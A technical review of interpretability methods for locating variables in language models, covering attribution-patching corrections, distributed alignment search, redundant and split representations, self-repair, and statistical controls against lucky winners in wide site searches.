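Zhang and Wang write that relevance patching makes circuits more faithful to the full network. They leave it out of their comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail. More faithful circuits are encouraging, but they don't show that relevance patching would keep a particular site on a shortlist.

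### Second-order corrections

Zhang and Wang's own method adds the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$g^{\top}d + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^{\top}H d$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the source and base activations, $g$ is the gradient, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. $H$ is far too large to compute in full, but the calculation needs only the product $Hd$, which can be found by differentiating $g^{\top}d$. In their tests, the calculation took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as plain attribution patching. For large swaps, they divide the path into several steps and apply the formula at each one.

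The steps matter in the softmax example because the second derivative in the flat region is as small as the first, so a single correction barely helps.

| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Real swap | 4.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.02 |
| Second-order correction, one step | 0.10 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | 4.75 |
| Integrated gradients, five midpoints | 4.46 |
| Recomputed softmax | 4.40 |

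Zhang and Wang tested the method on models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, completing facts, and continuing a range of years with a larger number. The baselines included plain attribution patching and integrated gradients. The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects.

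| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

With five steps, the method removed between 6% and 84% of the error across 13 combinations of model and task. The gains on factual tasks were small. For Pythia on the indirect-object task, a single step more than doubled the error because the swap was too large for a local approximation.

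Curvature may not explain all of the remaining error. With enough points, integrated gradients for a single head should converge to the real effect, but on Pythia's indirect-object task the error rose from 17.3% with 10 points to 18.5% with 35. This suggests that the estimate and the real swap don't measure quite the same thing.

Zhang and Wang also divide the second-order term by the first-order estimate to get a reliability score. A high score means the estimate could be badly wrong. In the softmax example the score is 5, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3, so the site is flagged even though a one-step correction doesn't work there. On Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components. Flagging 40% of a grid of 1,560 sites would mean running 624 real swaps per pair.

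The correction is hard to apply to a whole grid. Zhang and Wang describe a way to calculate it for all components together in two backward passes, but the result also includes the interactions between components. These could be very strong in the residual stream, where neighbouring layers hold much the same vector. If 26 layers passed a vector on unchanged, each site's correction would be 26 times too large. Calculating one site's correction separately takes at least one backward pass, which is about as much computation as the real swap, and the swap is exact.

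### Learning the errors from a few real swaps

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, estimate the errors by measuring some of them. Their method, Guided-AP, has a version for a single prompt pair:

1. Score every component with attribution patching.
2. Sort the components into eight equal groups by absolute score, and carry out real swaps on a small sample drawn evenly from the groups.
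3. Take the median difference between real effect and score in the sample, and add it to the score of every unmeasured component.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on real swaps for the components with the highest absolute scores.

The sample has to include components with low scores. When Zhang and colleagues instead estimated the shift from the high-scoring components they had already measured, the error rose in eight of nine combinations of model and task.

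They tested this version on neurons, with 256 real swaps per layer. The tasks were indirect object identification, fact completion and subject-verb agreement. The main baseline used the same running time to do real swaps on the highest-scoring neurons and left the other scores unchanged. Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17 to 26% in Gemma-2-9B, 11 to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18% in Qwen3-32B. On a smaller set of Gemma prompts, it also had lower error than the second-order correction and integrated gradients.

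A second version learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested it on attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For effects averaged over many factual prompts, it removed 75 to 79% of the error without any real swaps on the new prompts, but on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to the choice of calibration measurements, which favoured heads with high scores.

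That choice also limits how much the method can help a search. On the factual prompts, the calibration measurements covered only 13 to 18% of the heads, and the rest kept their original scores. A head whose score is wrongly close to zero is unlikely to be among those measured, so the error may go undetected.

### Keeping the right sites on the shortlist

A correction to gradient scores can lower their average error and still make the shortlist worse. GIM, a method by Edin, Csordás and colleagues, changes how gradients pass through the softmax. In Zhang and Wang's tests on Pythia-410M, it reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6% on 20 prompts. But on factual prompts, its top five heads included only 29% of the real top five, compared with 31% for plain attribution patching. In Gemma-2-2B, GIM lowered the share from 47% to 29%.

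Guided-AP's single-pair version adds the same number to every unmeasured score, which leaves their order unchanged. Ranking by absolute value can change the order of positive and negative scores, but it still can't distinguish an important neuron with a score near zero from the others near zero. Guided-AP reduces average error by correcting small errors in thousands of neurons. In the single-pair tests, both Guided-AP and the baseline found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, so there was little room for improvement. The version that learns from earlier prompts also showed no clear improvement in finding the top ten, even where it removed three-quarters of the error.

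The studies differ in how directly they test the shortlist.

| Method | Extra computation per pair | Test of the shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| AtP* | Up to two forward passes, plus one backward pass per layer for GradDrop | Passes needed to find and confirm the top components |
| Integrated gradients, everything moved together | One forward and one backward pass per point | Quality of whole circuits |
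| Second-order correction | One extra backward pass per step if all components share it | Overlap with the real top heads |
| Guided-AP, single pair | 256 real swaps per layer | Share of the top ten found |

Kramár and colleagues' measure is the most relevant to a search, because a method scores badly if it ranks even one important component far down. Requiring only 90% of the top components, instead of all of them, showed that AtP* had missed only a small minority.

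The second-order correction clearly helps in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. A head in layer 4 that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest real effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. Without the correction, a shortlist of 20 would have missed this head. A shortlist of 27 would also have kept it, with only seven more real swaps per pair, so the simplest remedy is often a longer list.

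On the task with years, the 20 heads that attribution patching ranked highest on a GPT-2 prompt included only 49% of the real top 20. A one-step correction left this share unchanged, and a five-step correction raised it to 54%.

Averaging gradient scores over prompts appears to help more than any of the corrections. On individual factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, the top five heads by gradient score included fewer than half of the real top five. When Zhang and Wang averaged the absolute scores over all the prompts, the top five heads by gradient score matched the real top five. A search that already uses 200 pairs gets this benefit without extra work.

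But averaging can't remove an error that recurs on every prompt. In a GPT-2 example, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and that a component's error on one set of prompts predicted its error on another. Averaging can also hide a site that has a real effect on only a few inputs. Kramár and colleagues saw components that responded only to a particular name. In the multiple-choice task, if each option is correct equally often, averaging would cut the score of a site that matters only when the first option is correct by about three-quarters. Ranking the sites separately for each option would avoid this.

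### Single vectors in the residual stream

There is less evidence about the sites that DAS uses. Kramár and colleagues tested only smaller components, and Zhang and colleagues tested neurons and whole heads.

Zhang and Wang tested their correction on residual-stream vectors, where it reduced the median error from 45% to 14% in Pythia-410M and from 42% to 14% in GPT-2 small. The number of measurements matches one per layer on each of 20 prompts, and the paper doesn't state the token position. The result supports the correction for these vectors, but it doesn't show whether the right position would rank above the wrong ones.

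These experiments compare the scores with real swaps or with known circuits. None of them uses the scores to choose sites for DAS, so they can't show how many good fits a gradient filter would discard. Even a perfect correction would only reproduce the effect of a full-vector swap, which can miss a site where the effects of two variables cancel.

For a 60-token prompt, real swaps at every site take so little computation compared with DAS that the researcher can avoid the approximation altogether.

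A 1,000-token prompt has 26,000 sites, so the researcher may need a shortcut. For a single pair, Kramár and colleagues recommend their block search, which starts by swapping many components at once. In the residual stream, each block should contain positions from only one layer, because a swap at a later layer overwrites an earlier-layer swap at the same position. With blocks of 20 positions, the first round takes 1,300 swaps, and testing every position in the ten best blocks takes another 200. The first round is worth repeating with the positions grouped differently, because two positions in a block can push the output in opposite directions and mask each other's effects.

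## Variables spread over several sites

Most of the searches so far rank sites one at a time. The exceptions are HyperDAS, which can select several tokens, and PLOT, which can combine neurons from different layers. Ranking single sites works only if intervening on one site is enough to change the variable. If the network stores the variable at two sites, every site can fail the test when intervened on alone, even though the network uses the variable.

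### Two copies of one variable

Suppose sites A and B each hold a copy of a variable that is 0 or 1, and the network outputs the logical OR of the two copies. If both copies are 1 in the base and 0 in the source, the high-level model predicts that swapping the variable changes the output to 0. Swapping only A leaves B at 1, so the output stays at 1, and swapping only B fails in the same way. DAS can't help, because no choice of subspace at A changes the value at B.

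The result depends on which input is the base:

| Copies in base | Copies in source | Predicted output | After swapping A or B | After swapping both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, each site has an IIA of 50%, which looks like chance. Scoring the two directions separately gives 0% and 100%, which points to a redundant copy.

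In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for circuits. Inserting values from a corrupted prompt into a normal run can't recover all the inputs to an OR. Inserting normal values into a corrupted run recovers them but misses inputs to an AND, whose output needs both inputs. A researcher with interchange pairs can run each pair in both directions, which only doubles the number of swaps.

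The direction of the swap matters a great deal for one attention head in GPT-2 small. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studied the indirect-object task, where this head helps copy the correct name to the output. Inserting the head's normal output into a run on a prompt without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 2.58. The reverse swap lowered it by only 0.29. The head ranks first among the model's 144 heads in one direction and twelfth in the other.

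Running the interchange in both directions doesn't always reveal the copies. If three sites each hold a copy of the variable and the network uses the majority value, swapping one site never changes the output, whichever input is the base, but swapping any two always does.

### A value in two halves

A network could also split the answer pointer between two sites. Site A could record whether the correct option is in the first pair (1 and 2) or the second (3 and 4), and site B could record whether it is first or second within that pair.

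Suppose the pointer is 4 in the base and 1 in the source. Swapping only A gives the second option of the first pair, so the pointer becomes 2. Swapping only B makes it 3, and it becomes 1 only when both are swapped.

There are 12 ways to change the pointer from one value to another. Swapping A alone gives the predicted answer in 4 of them, swapping B alone in another 4, and swapping both in all 12. Each site therefore has an IIA of 33% on sensitive pairs, and a strict threshold would discard both. In the 4 cases where both halves differ, swapping only one site selects an option that is correct in neither prompt. This is a clue that the variable is split between the sites, but IIA counts it as an ordinary failure, so the researcher has to look at the answers to find it.

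In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measured a partial effect of this kind in four models that judge whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the logit margin in favour of the correct verdict. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, giving a single neuron the value it takes on the opposite statement reduced the margin, summed over a true and a false statement, from 7.78 to 3.67.

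The margin stayed positive, so the original verdict still had the higher logit on average. Most of these swaps would probably count as failures under IIA, even though the neuron carries about half of the effect. Recording the logit difference alongside IIA would distinguish this neuron from one with no effect.

### Searching for sites that work together

The number of ways to choose two of the 1,560 layer and position sites in a 60-token Gemma prompt is

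$$\binom{1560}{2} = \frac{1560 \times 1559}{2} = 1{,}216{,}020$$

Running one DAS fit for every pair of sites would take 2.3 years at 59 seconds per fit. Repeating those fits for two variables and ten subspace sizes would take about 45 years, even if both sites in a pair always had the same subspace size. There are about 632 million ways to choose three sites.

Full-vector swaps are more practical. Testing every combination of two sites on 200 base-source pairs takes 243 million altered forward passes, about as much computation as 6,100 full-length fits, or four days on one A40. Testing only combinations within a single layer reduces their number to 46,020 and the time to under four hours. This restriction is reasonable because later layers receive information only through the current layer's vectors, so two copies that exist at the same time both appear in that layer. The restricted search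 fails if the network uses one half of a value before it computes the other.

Greedy addition takes even less computation. The researcher tests every site, keeps the best one swapped, and then tests every other site alongside it. Finding two sites takes 3,119 tests. The method works for the split pointer because each half succeeds on some pairs. In the OR example, with both copies at 1 in the base, every site scores zero in the first round. A random choice would pick one of the two copies only once in 780 attempts, and after a wrong choice every site scores zero in the second round too.

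The researcher can also work backwards, starting with every position in a layer swapped and restoring them one at a time. If restoring a position undoes the change in the output, the researcher keeps it swapped. This finds both copies in the direction that greedy addition misses, where both must be swapped to change the output. In the other direction, swapping one copy is enough, so the search drops whichever copy it restores first. Swapping every position makes the network continue the source run exactly, so the search has to use input pairs where the predicted output is the source's own answer.

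Another approach is to swap one position at several adjacent layers in the same run. This helps when attention keeps restoring the base value from a copy at another position, because the swap at the next layer overwrites the restored value. For windows of five layers, the grid needs 22 × 60 = 1,320 tests. Each window still covers only one position, so it can miss a variable with copies at two positions, and attention can restore the base value again above the window. At the final token, a window of full-vector swaps has the same effect as a single swap at its top layer, because no other position reads the layers in between.

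A learned mask with one value per site and a penalty on the number of sites swapped can search all the sites at once. If one copy is enough, the penalty removes the other, and the starting values can determine which one remains. Chen and colleagues found this kind of instability in circuits for the indirect-object task. With 5,000 edges, combining both swap directions reduced the average difference between two runs by about 510 edges for a mask method and by 127 for a greedy search. The combined circuits reproduced the model's normal behaviour about as well as the old ones, so testing that behaviour alone wouldn't have revealed the missing copies.

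### Joint DAS across a layer

Joint DAS, which Pîslar and colleagues used on GPT-2 small, combines the vectors from several positions into one long vector and learns a subspace of it. For a 60-token prompt in Gemma, the combined vector has 138,240 numbers. A full rotation matrix would have 19 billion parameters, but learning 16 rows takes 2.2 million. With two variables and ten subspace sizes, fitting all positions in a layer together takes 520 fits across the model, compared with 31,200 if each position is fitted separately.

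A successful joint fit shows that a subspace of the layer works but doesn't identify which positions matter. The researcher can find them by removing positions from the fit until IIA falls. The long vector also makes it easier for DAS to overfit 200 pairs, and the prompts have to match position by position.

A joint fit can also succeed before the model has computed the variable. Suppose the model is adding three numbers and still holds the first two at their own tokens. Swapping both numbers changes the answer exactly as swapping their stored sum would, so the sum gets a high IIA although the model hasn't added anything. Researchers can detect this by fitting the two numbers separately, because if they can still swap each number alone, the sum hasn't yet replaced them.

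### Backups and self-repair

Early evidence that networks can compensate for a missing part came from removing components. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that after one attention layer is knocked out, another increases its effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this self-repair across several model families and sizes when they removed single attention heads. The repair was incomplete and varied between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect. They traced part of it to the scaling in the final normalisation layer and part to small sets of neurons.

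The best-documented case is again the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers identified three heads that copy the correct name and eight backup heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) removed those three heads, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

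Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the unaltered network, with the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when removed alone. Correcting the errors in gradient scores therefore wouldn't be enough to find such a backup.

Their method measures each component's effect with the main heads in place and again after removing them, then ranks components by the increase. This takes about two runs per candidate on each prompt, so the number of runs grows only linearly with the number of candidates. The method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best gradient score from the unaltered network. Removing other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, lowered the method's figure to 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing.

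This method is useful as the second round of a greedy search, but the researcher has to supply the main heads. When two copies are equally strong, neither may stand out in the first round. The evidence from other models is also weaker. Gong and colleagues used the method in eight of them to complete circuits that continue repeated text. The heads it selected did better than random ones in all eight models, but better than the next most obvious candidates in only five.

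Vaidyanathan and colleagues used interchange interventions instead of removing heads. They prove that the effect of a joint swap equals the sum of the single effects plus an interaction for every combination of two or more components. For two sites,

$$E(A,B) = E(A) + E(B) + I(A,B)$$

where $E$ is the drop in the output and $I$ is the interaction. In the first row of the OR table, this gives 1 = 0 + 0 + 1. Measuring $I$ takes four runs: the base, each swap alone, and both together.

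Their results suggest that not all of the documented backups act as backups. Three had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were intact, so they seem to contribute separately rather than compensate for the main heads. The effect of a fourth rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after the main heads were swapped out, as expected of a real backup. A fifth switched from hurting the correct answer to helping it.

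Swapping more sites at once doesn't always have a larger effect. Swapping the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while swapping all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. A search that adds sites only while the effect grows can therefore stop too early or keep the wrong sites.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute the usual explanation of self-repair, in which a backup switches on only after a failure. They varied the strength of the swap, moving the main neurons gradually from their base value to the value for the opposite statement. The contributions of most later components changed roughly in a straight line, whereas those of a backup should stay flat at first and then rise. Of 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those pushed against the main neurons. In their view, these components oppose the signal all the time, and removing the signal also removes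 their opposition.

The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch in these models. But the test in the four larger models covers one true-or-false task, and the researchers chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern.

With either mechanism, a swap changes the output by less than the site's own contribution. A researcher can check for this by holding later components at their unaltered values during the swap. After removing the main heads, Gong and colleagues held the documented backups at their unaltered values, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

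### Different algorithms for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues found that in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, no partial sum of the three numbers fully accounted for the model's answers. A variable split between tokens can't easily explain this, because they fitted all the token positions together. A general failure of training is also unlikely, since their fits for the total succeeded at every layer.

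One proposal is a combined causal model, which assigns different inputs to different algorithms. When adding three numbers, for example, the model might add the first two first for some inputs and still hold all three separately for others. Any remaining inputs go to a trivial algorithm that stores only the final answer and so doesn't describe the intermediate steps. The combined model's strength is the share of inputs assigned to the nontrivial algorithms.

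To find the assignment, they test swaps between all 1,000 possible inputs in both directions. For each algorithm, they start with the inputs on which it succeeds most often and add more until IIA would fall below a chosen threshold. They assign the largest of these sets to its algorithm, then repeat the process with the remaining inputs.

At layer 7, combined models explained more inputs than single algorithms when the IIA threshold was high. The same was true in a second task, where GPT-2 small evaluated short logical expressions. At layer 10, single algorithms explained at most half of the 64 inputs with perfect IIA, while one combination explained 75% and another 88%. At a threshold of 80%, each single algorithm explained all the inputs, so a researcher using that threshold would have seen no need to combine them.

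The procedure chooses inputs using the same swaps it then uses to measure IIA, so selection probably accounts for some of the gain. The chosen inputs also don't have to follow a rule a person could state. Testing a rule such as "add the first two numbers first when the first number is small" on new inputs would provide stronger evidence.

### Reading a low score at every site

If every site has low IIA, the network may not follow the proposed algorithm. Training may also have stopped in a poor local optimum, or the network may have spread the variable over several sites. Wu and colleagues add that the network may represent the variable in a highly non-linear way.

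A wrong algorithm can score well above zero. On Alpaca, the two algorithms that Wu and colleagues rejected had best IIAs of 0.70 and 0.72, because their predictions often agree with the network's output by chance. A random rotation gives about 0.60 for these algorithms.

A small example shows how DAS can fail on a non-linear code. Suppose a site holds two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, each either 1 or −1. One variable is $h_1$, and the variable under test is the product $h_1h_2$. Changing the product while keeping $h_1$ requires changing $h_2$, but copying $h_2$ from the source gives the right product only when $h_1$ is the same in both inputs. No single direction works for every pair of inputs, and swapping both numbers also copies $h_1$. If the researcher first converts the vector to the coordinates $h_1$ and $h_1h_2$, swapping the second coordinate always works.

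The table gives an experiment for each pair of explanations.

| Explanations to separate | Experiment | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Spread-out variable or non-linear code | Full-vector swaps at one site and then at several, on pairs that differ only in the variable | Success at one site suggests a non-linear code; success only at several suggests a spread-out variable |
| Spread-out variable or failed optimisation | More seeds at single sites, then joint DAS across the layer | Success at one site suggests that the earlier training failed; success only in the joint fit suggests a spread-out variable |
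| Non-linear code or failed optimisation | More seeds and starting points for DAS, then an invertible non-linear map | Success with DAS suggests that the earlier training failed; success only with the map suggests a non-linear code |
| Wrong algorithm or spread-out variable | Joint DAS for the variable, with separate fits for the quantities it combines | Joint success after those quantities can no longer be swapped alone suggests a spread-out variable; failure at every layer suggests a wrong algorithm |
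| Wrong algorithm or non-linear code | DAS for rival algorithms, and a non-linear map for the original one | Success for a rival suggests a wrong algorithm; success with the map suggests a non-linear code |
| Wrong algorithm or failed optimisation | The same training settings on a variable that must be present, such as the final total, and more seeds for the original variable | Failure on the known variable points to training; success there, with no gain from more seeds, suggests a wrong algorithm |

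Full-vector swaps are a good first step because they copy a variable however the network encodes it. Success is guaranteed in the lowest layer at the only token that differs between the two inputs, and in the top layer at the final token, so the researcher should ignore both sites. A non-linear map needs new test pairs and a control on a network with random weights, because a flexible map can create a variable that the original network doesn't use.

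## Testing the site that wins a wide search

A network may use a variable even when every site scores low. A wide search can also produce a high score at a useless site. This risk grows with the number of sites, because the researcher reports the highest score and each added site is another chance for a lucky result.

### The best of 520 useless sites

Suppose a network answers yes or no, and a swap at a useless site gives the predicted answer half the time. On 200 test pairs, the site gets 100 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. The chance that it gets 121 or more right is roughly 1 in 500, so among 520 useless sites about one should do so. The expected IIA of the best site is

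$$0.5 + 3.05\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.61$$

where 3.05 is the average maximum of 520 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. An IIA of 0.61 would be good evidence against chance at a site chosen in advance, but it means nothing for the winner of this search.

The expected best score among useless sites rises slowly as the search widens, from about 0.65 for 31,200 candidates to 0.68 for 1.87 million. More test pairs lower this score a lot. With 1,000 pairs, the best of 520 useless sites scores only about 0.55.

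The calculation applies to tasks with two possible answers, such as the equality task and Alpaca's price task. On sensitive pairs in the multiple-choice task, a swap that does nothing scores zero, so luck alone rarely produces a false winner, but it still inflates the winner's score. If ten subspace sizes all have a true IIA of 0.90 and their errors are independent, the highest score measured on 200 pairs will be about 0.93 on average.

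### Sites that share their errors

In a real search, the sites' scores are correlated, because the researcher scores every site on the same pairs and neighbouring layers hold much the same vector, so swaps there tend to succeed and fail together. If the scores of every two sites have correlation $\rho$, the factor 3.05 shrinks to $3.05\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The expected best score among 520 useless sites is 0.58 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.53 for a correlation of 0.9.

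The shared part of the error remains, though. At a correlation of 0.9, an unrepresentative set of 200 pairs can easily move all the scores up or down together by 3 points. Five neighbouring layers that each score 0.60 may look like five separate confirmations when their scores reflect the same sampling error.

For full-vector swaps, the researcher can measure the effect of selection without assuming a correlation:

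1. Store the network's answer for every site and pair.
2. Shuffle the predicted answers among the pairs.
3. Rescore every site and record the best IIA.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times.

The scores recorded across shuffles show how well the best site does when the predictions are unrelated to the pairs. Shuffling preserves the correlations between sites and needs no new forward passes. With DAS, however, every shuffle requires new fits, so the procedure is practical only for a shortlist of sites.

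### Separate pairs for choosing and testing

The simplest remedy is to test the winning site on pairs that were not used to choose it. A useless site that scored 0.61 in the search will score 0.50 on average on new pairs, and with 200 of them it will usually score between 0.43 and 0.57. Chang and colleagues do this in PLOT and make no further choices after scoring the winner. If a researcher searches again after a disappointing test, the final result needs new test pairs.

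Splitting the prompts before forming pairs is safer than splitting the pairs at random. Twenty prompts form 380 ordered pairs, so a random split of those pairs puts the same prompts on both sides. Pairs that share prompts also contain less information than the same number of independent pairs. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, therefore count a pair and the same pair with base and source swapped as one unit when they calculate uncertainty.

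### Sites that failed on new addition problems

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) searched for the carry in four-digit addition. The study used the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct at two stages of training, after supervised fine-tuning and after all post-training. Each pair of inputs differed in the carry into one column. A swap succeeded only if it changed that column's digit as predicted and left the rest of the answer unchanged.

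Dalton ran Boundless DAS at four layers and two token positions, with 1,024 training pairs, and used a separate set of 256 tuning pairs to compare three seeds at the selected site. On 64 held-out pairs, the winner reached an IIA of 1.6% in the earlier model and 12.5% in the later one.

The search hadn't found a site that worked even on the tuning pairs, where the same interventions reached only 3.1% and 9.4%. It may have missed one, because the four layers it tested were eight apart, leaving seven untested between each neighboring pair. Simple classifiers could predict the incoming carry from activations at the last prompt token 71 to 74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. The activations therefore held some information about the carry, even though the swaps couldn't control it.

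Dalton's full-vector swaps better illustrate why a second set of problems is necessary. The screening covered 31 layer boundaries and three lengths of text, or 93 combinations, on 16 problems. If all 93 were useless but had an even chance of success on each problem, the best would still succeed on about 13 of the 16. Dalton ranked the combinations by changes in log probability rather than by successes, but 16 problems are few for that measure too. On 64 new problems, the main selected combination had almost no average effect on the target digit and never produced the complete predicted answer.

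### Random rotations and random networks

Testing the winning site on held-out pairs reduces the risk that it won by luck in the choice of pairs. Success on those pairs still doesn't show that the alignment depends on anything the network learned, because a flexible method might succeed in any network, trained or not.

One control replaces the trained rotation with a random one. At Alpaca's best early site, this lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.53. The control shows how much of the score comes from the balance of labels, but not what training could achieve without real structure, because the random rotation is untrained.

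A small random subspace also barely changes the vector. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which removes a subspace during fine-tuning, acknowledges that a random subspace may have less effect simply because it removes less of the vector. The study also used only one random subspace, which can't show how much the results vary between draws. A fairer control for DAS would use many random subspaces that change the vector about as much as the learned one.

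Wu and colleagues also trained Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA-7B network with random weights, which has the same architecture as Alpaca but can't do the task. IIA ranged from 0 to 69% across token positions, so even the best position scored barely higher than the 66% from always giving the most frequent answer. Training had found directions that pushed the output towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between the two. Training could also find directions that pushed the output towards "dog" and "give".

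The two networks differed much more when the researchers changed the task. For the random network, the IIA fell to 0 on every robustness check and when they moved the alignment to a second random network. In Alpaca, the best IIA was still 0.83 after they added irrelevant sentences to the prompt. An alignment trained with price bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars reached 0.95 when tested with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. Wu and colleagues expect chance alignments to be more common in very large models, which would make these checks more important there.

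The blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* tested DAS on a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The high-level model has one variable for negation and one for the relation between two key words.

| Condition | IIA |
|---|---|
| Trained network, best of three seeds | 0.952 |
| Random output classifier | 0.947 |
| Random classifier and top layer | 0.682 |
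| Completely random network, best of three subspace sizes | 0.393 |
| Trained network, shuffled predictions | 0.507 |
| Trained network, random variables | 0.503 |

The post concludes that DAS passes, and the last three rows support this. But the random network's score is hard to interpret because it is below the post's chance level of 0.50. A network that always gives the same answer scores 0.333 on an F1 measure averaged over two balanced classes, and the post's damaged networks have this task score. The post may report IIA on the same F1 scale.

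The third row is less reassuring, because DAS still reached 0.68 with a random top layer, when the network couldn't do the task. The post also cites Geiger and colleagues, who got an IIA of 0.64 from a random equality network whose hidden layer was 256 times as wide as its input. Shuffled predictions were also a fairly easy test, because DAS trained on 24,000 examples and couldn't memorise them all. It could fit far more noise with 200 pairs. Plausible but wrong algorithms are a harder test, and the two that Wu and colleagues rejected for Alpaca still scored about 0.7.

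### Directions that are normally inactive

A learned direction can produce the predicted output through a part of the network that ordinary inputs never activate. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* illustrates the problem with a small network, which can be written as

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The network copies its input to its output through $h_3$. The output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ is zero for every input.

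With $x = 0$ as the base and $x = 1$ as the source, swapping along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ adds 0.5 to both, because the two inputs differ by 1 in $h_1$. The output becomes 1, as predicted, although $h_3$ keeps its base value. This happens because the swap activates $h_2$, a neuron that the network never uses. In a search, a site containing only $h_1$ and $h_2$ could win with a perfect IIA, even though swapping its full vector has no effect on the output.

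The paper proposes two checks. The first is to remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output and swap only the rest. Here that leaves $h_2$, which is zero in both inputs, so the effect disappears. The second is to compare how much the two parts vary over ordinary inputs. In this network only $h_1$ varies.

Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. An ignored component is not necessarily a sign of an illusion. In the two-neuron network from the first section, the output depends only on $h_1 + h_2$ and ignores the difference between the neurons, but the correct direction for *p* includes some of that difference. Without that component, the intervention swaps the sum, which copies *q* as well as *p*.

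When the base is *p* = 0, *q* = 1 and the source is *p* = 1, *q* = 0, swapping only the sum gives 1.28 and the output false, but the algorithm and the correct direction both give true. The first check would therefore reject a correct alignment. The second check wouldn't reject it, because the sum varies from 0 to 1.88 over ordinary inputs and so isn't inactive.

### Effects larger than the full swap

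Tanyel and Ayvaz look for a more general cause in the training objective. They compare swaps along learned directions with full-vector swaps on 90 tasks in fourteen models, measuring how far each swap moves the log odds towards the source's answer. A full-vector swap at the last vector before the output reproduces the source's output exactly. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping along a single DAS direction there moved the log odds three times as far as the full-vector swap did.

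One part of a vector can have a larger effect than the whole if the rest pushes the output back. Cross-entropy training favours such parts because it keeps rewarding a larger effect. Suppose the output depends on the same direction in every pair, at an angle $\theta$ to the average change from base to source. To first order, the largest effect of any single direction, relative to the full swap, is

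$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

This is 1.2 at 45 degrees and 3.4 at 80 degrees. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the full swap, its effect came close to that target, so most of the excess was due to the objective.

In lower layers, cross-entropy DAS had effects even at sites where a full-vector swap had no significant effect, mostly by changing how much later layers attended to different tokens. A wide search could pick such a site. But a full-vector swap can also fail at a site the network uses if another copy of the variable exists. To allow for this, Tanyel and Ayvaz also swap one other part of the sentence in the same layer and measure how much swapping the site adds. If it still adds nothing, a high IIA from DAS is weak evidence that the network uses the site.

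The full swap is a fair reference only when the predicted output is the source's answer. On a multiple-choice pair that changes both the position and the letters, a pointer swap should give C while the source's answer is F, so a correct DAS alignment should beat the full swap. Pairs that differ only in the variable under test avoid this problem. The researcher should also record log odds, because IIA can't show an excess over the full swap on pairs where it already succeeds.

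### Alignments that fit almost any algorithm

DAS can only choose directions, which limits what it can fit. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such a limit, almost any algorithm can be matched to almost any network. They allow any invertible function in place of DAS's rotation. The function converts the activation vector to new coordinates, the researcher swaps some of them, and the inverse function converts the result back.

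The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Every layer gives each input a different vector.
- For every possible output, each layer has some vector that produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

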